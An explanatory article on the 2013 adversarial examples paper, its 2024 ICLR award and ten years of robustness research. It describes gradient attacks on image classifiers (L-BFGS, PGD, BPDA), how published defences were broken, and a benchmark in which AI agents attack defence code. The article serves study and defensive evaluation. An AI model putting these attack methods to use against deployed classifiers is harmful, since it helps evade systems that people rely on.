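# "Intriguing properties of neural networks": the 2013 adversarial examples paper, its ICLR 2024 Test of Time recognition and a decade of robustness research

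## What did the 2013 paper find, and what did the 2024 award recognise?

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) is a machine learning paper by Christian Szegedy, Wojciech Zaremba and five co-authors, most of them then at Google or New York University. They posted it online on 21 December 2013 and last revised it in February 2014. Its best-known result is that a change so slight that a person hardly notices it can make an image classifier mislabel a picture it had labelled correctly. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples, and a large research field adopted the name. In 2024, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, made the paper runner-up for its first Test of Time award.

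An image classifier takes in a picture as a list of pixel values, x, computes a score for each class, and outputs f(x), the class with the highest score. A neural network does this in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights, applies a simple fixed function to the results and passes them on. To set the weights, a training program computes the loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct labels. It then uses the gradient to find a small change to each weight that would lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats.

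An attacker can use the same calculation to change the pixels while keeping the weights fixed. The change is the perturbation, r, and the altered picture is x + r. There are several ways to measure a perturbation's size. The L2 norm is its overall length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one pixel value, and much of the later research uses it.

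Whether a classifier counts as secure depends on the threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows and may change. Ian Goodfellow, one of the 2013 paper's seven authors, explains in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) that an attack is white-box when the attacker has full access to the model. In *Wild Patterns* (2017), their history of the field, Biggio and Roli recommend testing in this setting because it measures the worst case. The 2013 attack was white-box because it needed the model's weights to compute the gradient.

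### Two findings

The first of the two "intriguing properties" concerns what individual units in a network represent. A unit is one number in a layer's output, and researchers were used to interpreting it by collecting the pictures that drive its value highest and looking for what they share. Szegedy and colleagues did the same with random directions, meaning random weighted sums of all the units in a layer, and the top pictures seemed to have just as much in common. They concluded that the meaning lies in the layer's space as a whole and not in its individual units. But they judged the likeness by eye, which is weak evidence because people are very good at finding a theme in random collections of things. The statistician Cosma Shalizi pointed this out in slides for a Carnegie Mellon reading group in November 2014, *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers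 (2014)*. Later measurements also went against the claim. *Network Dissection* (2017) introduced a test that counts how many distinct visual concepts a layer's units match as the layer's axes are rotated. In the follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), individual units matched most concepts better than linear combinations did.

The second finding made the paper famous. Szegedy and colleagues started from an assumption that people rarely bothered to state: if a network classifies a picture correctly, it will give the same answer for any picture very close to it. To test this they went looking for the nearest failure. For a picture x and a wrong label l, they posed the problem

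minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1.

The limits on the pixels only ensure that the result is still a valid picture. The awkward part is the condition f(x + r) = l, which either holds or fails and so has no slope for a search to follow. They therefore solved a softer problem:

minimise c·‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l), with the same limits on the pixels.

The second term is low when the network confidently assigns the wrong label l, so minimising it moves the picture towards that label, while the first term keeps the picture close to the original x. The constant c sets how much weight the first term gets relative to the second. If c is too large, the search stays too close to x to reach the wrong label, and if c is too small, the search changes the picture more than it needs to. The researchers therefore ran the minimisation for a series of values of c,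 looking for the smallest perturbation that still produced the wrong label.

For each run the researchers used box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard optimisation routine. It computes the gradient at successive points, uses these gradients to estimate how the function curves, and chooses its next step from that estimate. "Box-constrained" means that it stays within the permitted range of pixel values. The routine would find the exact minimum if the loss were bowl-shaped, but a neural network's loss is not, so a shorter perturbation than the one found may exist.

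### How small, and how general?

The search succeeded on every picture they tried, for small networks that read handwritten digits, a large network trained on frames from YouTube, and AlexNet, which had won the 2012 ImageNet image recognition competition. In the paper's best-known illustration, a school bus and several other unrelated things are all classified as "ostrich".

Most of the exact numbers come from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in grey images of 28 by 28 pixels. An average distortion of about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), reduced the accuracy of the network under attack to 0%. Because the search continues until it finds an error, the small size of the distortion is more informative than the 0% accuracy. When Szegedy and colleagues instead added random Gaussian noise of size 1.0, about sixteen times as large, the digits became hardly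 readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right.

The 2013 paper gives the average distortion per pixel as a root mean square, the square root of the mean squared pixel change. Later papers usually give the L2 norm, which uses the sum of the squared changes instead of the mean, so the figures need converting before they can be compared. The L2 norm is larger by the square root of the number of pixels, which is 28 for MNIST's 784-pixel images. For a network with an average distortion of 0.058, the L2 norm is therefore about 1.6.

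A perturbation of length 1.6 is larger than it sounds. Goodfellow measured the distances between real MNIST digits of different classes, excluding the 1s, and found that the closest pair, a 4 and a 9, were 2.83 apart. The perturbation would cover more than half that distance, though most pairs are further apart. It is hard to see because it spreads thinly over many pixels, whereas a 4 and a 9 differ by a stroke in one place.

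Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial examples made for one network could also fool networks with different weights. They split the MNIST training images into two halves, then trained two networks with different layouts on the first half and one network on the second. They made adversarial examples for one of the first two networks and tested them on the other two. The network with a different layout but the same training data got 26.2% of them wrong, and the network trained on the second half got 5.9% wrong. With random noise of the same size, error rates were between 2% and 3%, about the same as on unaltered images.

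So the tendency of an adversarial example to work on a second model, which researchers call transfer, was real but modest at the original size: about 94 in 100 of the altered digits had no effect on the independently trained network. Then the team enlarged the perturbations to an average of 0.1 per pixel, and the two error rates rose to 98% and 43%. Random noise of that size still caused under 3%. (The formula they print for the enlargement divides by the L2 length, which would in fact have shrunk the perturbation; the label in their results, a standard deviation of 0.1, is surely what they meant.)

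An average of 0.1 corresponds to an L2 length of 2.8, practically the distance between Goodfellow's closest 4 and 9, so the 43% comes from a threat model that allows rather large perturbations. But the comparison with noise holds at equal length. The damage comes from the direction of the perturbation, and two networks trained on entirely different pictures are weak in some of the same directions. This may be the paper's most awkward result for security, because an attacker who cannot see a model's weights can train a substitute, attack that, and hope that the result transfers.

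### Stretching, layer by layer

None of these networks was overfitting in any obvious way, and they did well on new test images. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the cause of the instability in how far each layer can stretch a small difference. The Lipschitz constant of a function φ is the smallest number L for which

‖φ(x + r) − φ(x)‖ ≤ L·‖r‖

holds for all x and r, in other words the largest factor by which the function can magnify a change. When layers follow one another their factors multiply, so the product of the layers' constants is an upper bound for the network. For a layer that multiplies by a matrix, the constant is the matrix's largest singular value, the most by which it can lengthen any vector. The fixed functions between AlexNet's layers mostly don't lengthen anything and add a factor of at most 1. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a recent review, still gives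 the bound in this form.

The 2013 bounds for AlexNet are 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers, which slide small filters over the image, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected layers after them. No single factor is alarming, but their product is roughly 790,000. In principle, the bounds therefore allow an invisible change to the input to become an enormous change in the output.

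The words "in principle" matter because the product is only an upper bound, and the network's true Lipschitz constant may be far below it. For example, one layer could multiply the first of two numbers by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer could multiply the first by 0.1 and the second by 10. Each layer has a Lipschitz constant of 10, so the bound for the pair is 100, but together they return every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. A network reaches the bound only if the direction each layer stretches most comes out aligned with the direction the next layer stretches most. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) shows that computing the true constant is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient general method. Its own product-style bound for AlexNet is 3.62 × 10⁷, "probably well above the true Lipschitz constant", and a finer approximation is about six times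 lower.

Even the true Lipschitz constant would not settle the matter, because it describes the worst point in the whole input space, which may be far from any photograph. Shalizi made this objection in 2014 and found the Lipschitz argument "not very persuasive" as an explanation.

Szegedy and colleagues wrote that large bounds do not imply that adversarial examples exist, but small bounds do rule them out, and the second point has proved more useful. Suppose the right class leads every other by 10 points in AlexNet's scores. A perturbation of length ‖r‖ can shrink the lead by at most √2 × 790,000 × ‖r‖, so the bound excludes errors only for perturbations shorter than about 0.00001. That guarantee is too weak to be useful in practice, but it would be useful if training could keep the factors in the bound small, and the paper ends its analysis by suggesting a penalty on them.

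### Pockets, and a first attempt at a remedy

Szegedy and colleagues tried to explain how a network could be right on about 98% of test digits yet have an error close to every one of them. They guessed that adversarial examples occupy "pockets" of extremely low probability. Random sampling would almost never land in one, so a test set would not reveal them. Yet the pockets might be dense, as the rational numbers are among the real numbers, so that there is one close to virtually every picture.

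The comparison with the rationals cannot be literally true, because the bound just described guarantees a small error-free zone around any picture that the network classifies correctly with some margin, and a dense set would leave no such zone. The guess makes sense only at the scale of differences people can see. The team also had not measured how common the pockets are. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing* (2014), by Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy, instead attributed the weakness to the networks being nearly linear.

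The paper also describes an early form of what is now called adversarial training. The team kept a pool of adversarial examples, continually replaced part of it with new ones, and mixed the pool into the MNIST training set. A small network with two hidden layers of 100 units reached a test error below 1.2% this way, compared with 1.6% for the same kind of network with only weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. The method helped only when the team also generated adversarial changes to the outputs of the inner layers, and changes at the higher layers seemed to help more than changes to the pixels.

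Both percentages are error rates on unaltered digits. They show that the examples were useful as extra training data, but not whether the resulting network was any harder to attack. Shalizi wondered at the time whether the procedure was "just shifting around the adversarial examples".

### Who found it first?

In an interview with Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, Szegedy dated the discovery of the effect to 2011 and said he had left the examples unpublished for almost two years because he was "too lazy". He and his manager had at one point planned a paper about blind spots in neural networks. Then Zaremba proposed a joint paper on various odd properties. Several people withdrew contributions they thought too dull, and what remained was mostly about adversarial examples. This explains the vague title, and probably also why the paper has two largely unrelated findings.

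The date is based largely on his memory. Popular Science's *Fooling the machine* dates the discovery to two years before a 2014 publication, which would make it 2012, and Goodfellow's earliest written record of it is a 2012 e-mail from Yoshua Bengio. Goodfellow also says he coined the term "adversarial examples" while helping to write the paper.

A group around Battista Biggio at the University of Cagliari, working in computer security, had already published a similar attack. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, by Biggio, Corona and colleagues, was presented at the European machine learning conference ECML in 2013 (the online copy dates from 2017). They too followed the gradient of a trained classifier with respect to its input. Their main target was software that detects malicious PDF files by counting keywords, where an attacker can easily add keywords but can't safely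 remove any. Adding between 5 and 10 keywords was almost always enough to get a malicious file past a linear classifier. Neural networks with one hidden layer were harder to evade at first, because their scores were too flat for the gradient to guide the search. When the team added a term that drew the search towards typical harmless files, these networks failed too. The attack also transferred between classifiers, working nearly as well when the attacker had only a substitute classifier built from 100 sample files. As an illustration, the team also altered an image of a handwritten 3 so that a classifier labelled it a 7.

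Biggio and Roli trace the idea of evading a classifier further back, to work on spam filters in 2004 and 2005. A linear filter gives each word a weight and adds up the weights. Biggio (2025) gives a toy example in *Wild Patterns*, a keynote lecture with the same main title as the history. A message scores +6 and counts as spam. The spammer writes "St4rt" for "start" and "b4ng" for "bang", which removes 3 points, and adds the innocent word "campus", which has a weight of −4. The message now scores −1 and gets through the filter, but people can still read it.

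In a lecture with a slide headed "ML Security Did Not Start in 2014", Biggio calls the work of Szegedy and colleagues an independent rediscovery. That seems fair given the dates. Goodfellow also describes the two efforts as concurrent and acknowledges that Biggio's appeared earlier.

The two teams had different aims, though. Biggio's team asked how much an attacker could achieve within a fixed limit on changes to the input. It sought errors made with high confidence, because a defender can correct a marginal error by moving the decision threshold slightly. Szegedy wanted to find out what deep networks had learned. According to Biggio and Roli, he and his co-authors expected that getting a network to classify one object as another would take visible changes to the object's shape or background, and were surprised that the changes were almost invisible. Showing this for deep networks on natural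 photographs was new. The timing also helped. Goodfellow recalls that until about 2013, image classifiers made so many ordinary mistakes that hardly anyone was interested in induced ones.

### The award

ICLR held its 2024 meeting in Vienna in May. To choose the winners of its new Test of Time award, its programme chairs reviewed papers from the 2013 and 2014 conferences for lasting impact. First place went to *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* by Diederik Kingma and Max Welling, which introduced the variational autoencoder, a widely used type of model that learns to generate data such as images. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* was the runner-up. Szegedy, by then at Elon Musk's company xAI, gave the talk for it, which the podcast Latent Space (2024) includes in its conference episode, starting at 1:07:34.

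In a three-sentence citation, the chairs credit *Intriguing properties of neural networks* with drawing attention to the fact that small, "almost imperceptible" variations in the input can make a network fail, and with having "helped spawn" research on both attacks and defences. "Helped" is accurate, given Biggio's earlier publication. The chairs do not mention the claim about random directions or assess whether any of the defences the paper prompted work.

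## Which defences failed, and why had they seemed to work?

Most of the defences proposed in the decade after the 2013 paper did not work. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, counts over 30 published defences that he has broken himself. Their original tests had produced good results, usually because the attacks were too weak to find the remaining errors.

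### Testing a defence

A tester first fixes the threat model, which includes how much an attacker may change each pixel. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual limit is a change of 8/255 to each pixel value, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. For MNIST's digits, the usual limit is 0.3. The tester then attacks a set of test pictures within that limit. Robust accuracy is the share of these pictures that the classifier still gets right.

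The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). Szegedy's team had looked for the shortest perturbation that causes an error. PGD instead takes the permitted size as given and looks for the highest loss within it. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, give the step, which for an L-infinity limit is

xᵢ₊₁ = Proj(xᵢ + α · sign(∇L(xᵢ, y))),

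where y is the correct label and α the step size. In words:

1. Start from a random point within the limit around the original picture.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. For each pixel, its sign tells the attacker whether brightening or darkening would raise the loss.
3. Move every pixel by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Return any pixel that has gone too far to the edge of the permitted range (the "projection"). If a pixel began at 0.50 and the limit is 0.03, a step to 0.54 becomes 0.53.
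5. Go back to step 2, often for hundreds of rounds.

Despite the name, the search climbs. An older and weaker attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single large step and stops.

When PGD fails on a picture, it may have missed an error within the limit. The measured robust accuracy is therefore only an upper bound on the true figure, and a careless attack leaves it too high. Tramèr's team re-tested a defence that trains several networks to make different mistakes. Its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 48% with a limit of 0.01. That test had run PGD for ten steps, each a tenth of the limit, so a pixel that started at its original value could reach the limit only if every step went the same way. Against the same defence, tripling the step size cut the accuracy to 26%. With 50 steps it was 20%, with 250 steps 10%, and with three random starts per picture 7%. A different kind of attack,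 which starts from a misclassified picture and works back towards the original, brought it to 5%, and repeating that attack a few times brought it to 0%.

### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, reported a defence that cut an attack's success rate from 95% to under 0.5%. It works on the softmax, the function at the end of a network that turns the class scores z into probabilities:

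probability of class i = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

The temperature, T, is normally 1. The team trained one network at a high temperature and used its output probabilities as labels to train a second network at the same temperature. They then ran the second network at temperature 1. They noted that this shrank the gradients attackers rely on by a factor of 10³⁰, and gave this as the reason for the defence's success.

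It also made the test misleading. A network trained at temperature 100 learns to make its scores about 100 times larger, to cancel the division by T. The right class's lead over another class grows from 10 points, for example, to 1,000. At temperature 1, the other class's probability relative to the leader's drops from about 0.00005 to exp(−1000), which a computer working in 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. Small changes to the picture no longer change the rounded probabilities, so the computed gradient is zero and the search has no direction to follow.

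In July 2016, in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner made three minor changes to a standard attack, including scaling the scores back down before the softmax. The modified attack made the network give the label they had chosen on 96.4% of MNIST digits. A month later, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, they introduced three new attacks that succeeded on every picture they tried.

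Distillation did force attackers to make somewhat larger changes to the images. The average L2 length of the change they needed rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 figure nearly doubled, but a change of length 0.60 spread over 3,072 pixel values is still very hard to see. The fast gradient sign method still failed even with the scores rescaled, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

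### Gradient masking

Defensive distillation is a case of gradient masking, which hides the direction in which an attacker should search but leaves the model's errors in place. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) looked for gradient masking in nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on it, and the three researchers broke six of those completely and one partly.

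They found three causes. Some defences include a step with no usable slope, such as rounding. They ran the real defence to get its output, but replaced that step with a smooth function that does nearly the same thing when computing the gradient, a trick they named Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Other defences are random, so the gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next, and the attacker averages over many runs. In a few defences, the picture passes through such a long chain of computation that the gradient vanishes or explodes, and the attacker has to rewrite the problem to bypass the chain.

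Thermometer encoding is a good example of the first cause. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. In its creators' own tests on CIFAR-10, the encoding combined with adversarial training reached 80% accuracy against white-box attacks at the usual limit, but only 67% against adversarial examples made for a different network. A white-box attacker can use those same examples, so the true white-box accuracy could not be above 67%. Athalye and colleagues reduced it to 30% with an attack that used a smooth approximation of the encoding. Adversarial training alone gives nearly 50%, so adding the encoding had reduced robustness.

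Their list of warning signs follows the same logic. Gradient masking is likely if a one-step attack beats one with many steps, if an attacker without the model's weights beats one who has them, or if random guessing finds errors that the gradient search misses. It is also likely if allowing a larger perturbation doesn't help the attacker, or if an attack with no limit on the perturbation succeeds less than 100% of the time. In each case, more information, more steps or a larger perturbation hasn't helped as it should, and the most likely explanation is that the attack's search is failing.

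### Thirteen more in 2020

According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defence papers that tried an adaptive attack, one designed against the particular defence, rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They retested thirteen recent defences from the leading machine learning conferences, twelve for images and one for speech recognition, and reduced the accuracy of every one. They chose the papers to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't estimate the failure rate across the whole literature, but they reported the result for every defence they chose.

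No new techniques were needed. Many authors had reused an adaptive attack that worked on an earlier defence without considering how their own defence differed. The table combines two results from the 2018 study with three from 2020, all at limits of about 0.031. The 2018 test of random resizing used ImageNet photographs, and the other four tests used CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Robust accuracy claimed | After the retest | What the first test got wrong | Retested by |
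|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding of the picture | 32.8% | 0% | The attack prepared for a few fixed random patterns; its authors thought covering more was "computationally impossible" | Athalye and colleagues |
| PixelDefend, which redraws the picture with a generative model | 46% | 9% | The authors ruled out an attack through the whole system as too costly and its gradients as too faint | Athalye and colleagues |
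| k-Winners-Take-All, which makes the scores jump on purpose, with adversarial training | 50% | 0.16% | The gradient held only for tiny steps; averaging it over 20,000 nearby points gave a usable direction | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Error-correcting codes across many networks | 57% | under 5% | Needless logarithms made the gradient numerically unstable | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Adversarially trained detectors that reject suspect pictures | 30% | 11% | The attack spent its allowance on fooling all the detectors when one was enough | Tramèr and colleagues |

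The last row had worried the attackers. They thought its authors had done everything right, and expected the defence to hold.

### The defence that got better under attack

In 2024 the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the top computer security conferences, accepted a defence called Sabre. It filters a picture before passing it to an adversarially trained classifier. Diallo and Patras reported that the best attacks against Sabre succeeded 11% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with 29% for the previous best defence.

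Two of their results could not be right. On a dataset of spoken commands, accuracy rose from about 84% without an attack to about 96% under PGD. They also reported classifying well over half of MNIST digits correctly when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.5. Such an attacker can turn any picture into the same plain grey rectangle, since no pixel is more than 0.5 from mid-grey. A classifier has to give every copy of that rectangle the same label, so it can get only about one in ten right.

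The rise in accuracy is the more useful sign because anyone can spot it in a table of results. Robust accuracy is measured on the worst case the threat model allows, and the attacker is allowed to leave the image unchanged, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. If it does in a test, the attack used was less effective than no attack. Diallo and Patras replied that their filter removes more noise when there is more to remove. That might explain why those particular altered inputs were easier to classify, but it doesn't make the test valid, since an attacker would not choose them.

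Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, traced the result to the evaluation code. The code used BPDA on a filter that already had a good gradient, replacing that gradient with a worse one. When he changed one line to remove the replacement, accuracy fell to 0% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Three more versions of the Sabre code followed. The first added a rounding step and a custom smooth approximation of it, whose slope was negative almost everywhere, so an attacker who followed it would move away from inputs that caused errors. Carlini substituted a correct approximation and completely broke the defence when it rounded to one decimal place. When it rounded every MNIST pixel to 0 or 1, his attack succeeded 21% of the time, compared with the 13% that other researchers had reported in 2017 for this kind of rounding without Sabre. The next version rounded values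 to eight levels, which made the gradient exactly zero and gave an apparent accuracy of 90%. Carlini turned the rounding off while searching for adversarial examples and back on to measure accuracy, which fell to 0%.

The last version had no rounding. In a recorded demonstration for his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini tested it with the defence's code. Clean accuracy was 92%. Under the attack in that code, accuracy rose to 100% on the subset of pictures he used. He reasoned that if stepping along the gradient made the classifier more accurate, stepping the other way should make it less accurate, so he replaced α with −α in the PGD formula. Accuracy dropped to 5% (4% in his written account), below the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes.

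Carlini does not settle why the gradient pointed backwards in this version, though retraining may have caused it. The 4% figure doesn't depend on the explanation, because the altered pictures are within the limit and the classifier gets them wrong. Carlini sent the pictures to the authors, who did not check them.

### Checklists and AutoAttack

Carlini and others published a checklist for testing defences in 2019, and the Sabre paper missed at least seven items on it. Its tests included no gradient-free attack, no random noise of the same size and no attack designed for Sabre's own filter. Its "adaptive" evaluation meant choosing the best of several ready-made attacks for each picture. The paper still passed review, a year after the same conference accepted a defence that supposedly withstood most attacks at a perturbation limit of 2.5, even though pixel values only run from 0 to 1.

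Passing a checklist is also weak evidence that a defence works. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) complain that researchers had begun to treat the absence of the five warning signs from 2018 as proof that a defence was sound. Some defences that add random noise mask their gradients without showing the usual signs. The 2018 paper had warned that its list might not cover every case.

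The other repair was to remove manual tuning. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein released in 2020, runs four attacks with no settings to choose. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) lists them: two forms of PGD with different losses, an attack called FAB that aims at chosen wrong classes, and Square, which uses no gradients. One of the PGD losses depends on ratios between score differences, so multiplying every score by 100 does not affect it. Square gives some protection against gradient masking in general. AutoAttack would have caught many of the failures above, and it is still the usual test. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool behind RobustBench, the main public ranking of defences.

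AutoAttack's weakness is that it is a fixed suite, so defenders know in advance what it will do. Croce and Hein called it a complement to adaptive attacks, and recent work supports this. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) addresses defences that give a network extra "dummy" classes. A standard attack pushes the picture out of its true class and into a dummy one, and the defence then recovers the right label. To succeed, an attack has to push the picture into a wrong class that isn't a dummy, which a fixed suite isn't designed to do.

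Old mistakes also recur by accident. Some of the vote-reading classifiers in *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) were so confident that their probabilities rounded to exactly 1 and 0 and their gradients vanished. The researchers had to modify AutoAttack's ratio loss to get around this. Defensive distillation had the same fault nine years earlier. Researchers now have much better tools than in 2016, but *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) still finds many robustness tests unreliable because they use mismatched models, unverified code and unequal amounts of computing.

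### AI agents as testers

Tramèr's team wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests this claim. An AI agent gets a defence's code, 1,000 pictures and a perturbation limit, and must return altered pictures. It has broken the defence if accuracy on the altered pictures is less than half the accuracy on the originals. The benchmark has 51 implementations of defences from published research and 24 tidy rewrites from a self-study course.

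To collect the 51, the team identified 211 distinct papers with defences and public code, but could get the code for only 46 of them to run. The rest of the code failed to run mostly because it depended on outdated software, and few outsiders will retest a defence they can't run.

In the version published in July 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that their best combination of agents broke 87% of the course exercises and 37% of the real defences, which is hard to reconcile with "cannot". The best single model they name, Claude Opus 4, broke 79% and 30%. These are the benchmark's latest scores, but much stronger models have come out since, so they probably understate what agents can do now.

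The other 63% are not necessarily sound. In the March version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 defences to run in a usable form, found a gradient for 22, made a one-step attack work on 13 and broke 11. Most of its failures came before it had started any real attack. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an early version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that version did not have.

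### What the defenders can say

Attackers worked out BPDA, the warning signs and much of the checklist by studying the broken defences. Code sharing also improved. Complete code was available for four of the nine defences in the 2018 study and for all thirteen in the 2020 study, at least on request. Twelve of the thirteen teams accepted that the attacks on their defences were effective, and the other did not reply.

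Not every defence collapsed. One version of the adversarially trained detectors, which classifies pictures by the detectors' scores, fell only from 55% to 37%. *Keep It Real* (2025) tests defences that compress a picture and rebuild it before classification. A plain compression model masked its gradients, but models that rebuild realistic detail lost only a little accuracy under a range of adaptive attacks. With a limit of 16/255, though, attacks using an approximate gradient sometimes worked better than those using the true one, which suggests that these models also do some masking.

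Two defences from 2018 held up most clearly, because Athalye and colleagues could not push their accuracy below the published claims. Both used adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, one kept 47% accuracy at the usual limit on perturbation size, and the other kept about 15% at half that limit. The 15% is much lower than the 80% claimed for thermometer encoding, but the researchers who reported it had properly attacked their own network before publishing.

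## Which defences worked, and how much did they achieve?

The two kinds of defence that have held up are adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples generated during training, and certified defences, which come with a mathematical guarantee. Adversarial training has achieved more in practice. On CIFAR-10, with changes to each pixel value limited to the usual 8/255, it raised the best robust accuracy (accuracy under attack) from 44% in 2018 to about 75% in 2024. An ordinary network scores about 0%.

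### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss on the training pictures. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average of the worst loss an attacker can cause:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over ‖r‖∞ ≤ ε of loss(f_θ(x + r), y) ].

The attacker's inner problem is to find the perturbation r, within the limit ε, that raises the loss on picture x the most, and the defender's outer problem is to choose weights that keep this worst loss low. In practice, the training program alternates between the two. It alters a small batch of pictures to attack the current network, adjusts the weights to lower the loss on those altered pictures, and then attacks the adjusted network on the next batch. Each batch needs new attacks because every change to the weights also changes where the network is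 weak.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the result depends on the approximation. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) writes the two main approximations as one formula with different numbers of steps. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy took a single gradient step in 2014. Aleksander Madry and colleagues took many, using PGD, in a paper posted in 2017 and presented at ICLR 2018.

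The number of attack steps used in training strongly affects robustness. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that networks trained with one-step attacks reached 75% robust accuracy under AutoAttack with a limit of 2/255, and 62% with 4/255. With 8/255, training ended at 84.9% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy. The network had learned to resist little beyond the single-step attack, so training had itself produced gradient masking. Three one-step methods modified to avoid this failure, two of which add random noise before the step, reached between 36% and 42% robust accuracy at the same limit.

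Bartoldson's team calculated that using the usual ten-step attack makes each round of training take about nine times as much computation as normal. Their best CIFAR-10 model took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train, even though the pictures are only 32 by 32 pixels.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Adversarial training also makes networks worse at classifying unaltered pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. For 41 of the CIFAR-10 models, there was a published result for an ordinary network of exactly the same design. The robust versions were 7.9 points less accurate on average, at roughly 88% instead of 96%, with about three times as many errors. The average gap was 8.5 points on ImageNet and 14 points on CIFAR-100, a collection similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes.

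Some loss of accuracy may be unavoidable. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) constructs a case in which it is. In its example, one feature of the input is +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. Another 10,000 features are each weakly related to the label, averaging +0.03 or −0.03 to match its sign, with a standard deviation of 1. The mean of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so it has the right sign 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can turn the average of +0.03 into −0.03, and the mean then has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. The same attack hardly affects the first feature, so a robust classifier has to rely on that feature and can be only 95% accurate.

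It is unclear how closely photographs resemble this case. People classify photographs accurately and are not fooled by most such changes, and the best models have become both more accurate and harder to fool since 2018.

### The record since 2018

The table shows five steps in the CIFAR-10 record on RobustBench at 8/255.

| Date | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
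| 2018 | Madry and colleagues | 87.1% | 44.0% | Many-step attacks during training |
| 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | 89.7% | 59.5% | Extra real pictures without human labels |
| 2023 | DM-AT, a training recipe that uses diffusion models | 93.3% | 70.7% | 50 million synthetic pictures |
| April 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.7% | 73.7% | A better balance of network size and data |
| June 2024 | MeanSparse | 93.6% | 75.3% | A filter added after training |

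MeanSparse was still first when Bunzel audited the ranking in July 2026, and the newest model in the ranking dated from 2024.

*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) added a filter to Bartoldson's finished network, before its activation functions, the simple fixed functions between layers. The filter replaces any value close to its usual average with that average. The team reasoned that small variations around the average reveal little about the class, but an attacker can exploit them. The output is flat inside the filtered range, so the gradient there is zero. The team acknowledge that this masks gradients, so the MeanSparse score should be read with some caution.

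They ran several checks on a small network. Under Square, an attack that uses no gradients, the filter improved accuracy by about 3 points. An attack designed around the filter cut the gain from 2.3 points to 2.0. The filter did almost nothing for an ordinary network at 8/255, which suggests that masking is not the main source of the gain. But they did not try the designed attack on the record model, and that attack kept the filter's flat step, whereas BPDA would substitute a sloped one. I would therefore treat 73.7% as the firmer figure.

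On ImageNet, where the usual limit is 4/255, the RobustBench leader is also a MeanSparse model, with 78.8% clean and 62.1% robust accuracy. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, report higher figures of 83.9% and 71.0% for a very large network that is not on Bunzel's list. They trained it on DataComp-1B, a collection of over a billion web pictures, and reduced the computation by shrinking most of the pictures to 84 pixels across and using attacks of only two or three steps. All but one of the 30 ImageNet models in Bunzel's audit used no extra data, so the ranking understates the robustness that is possible with larger-scale training.

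### Data, size and algorithms

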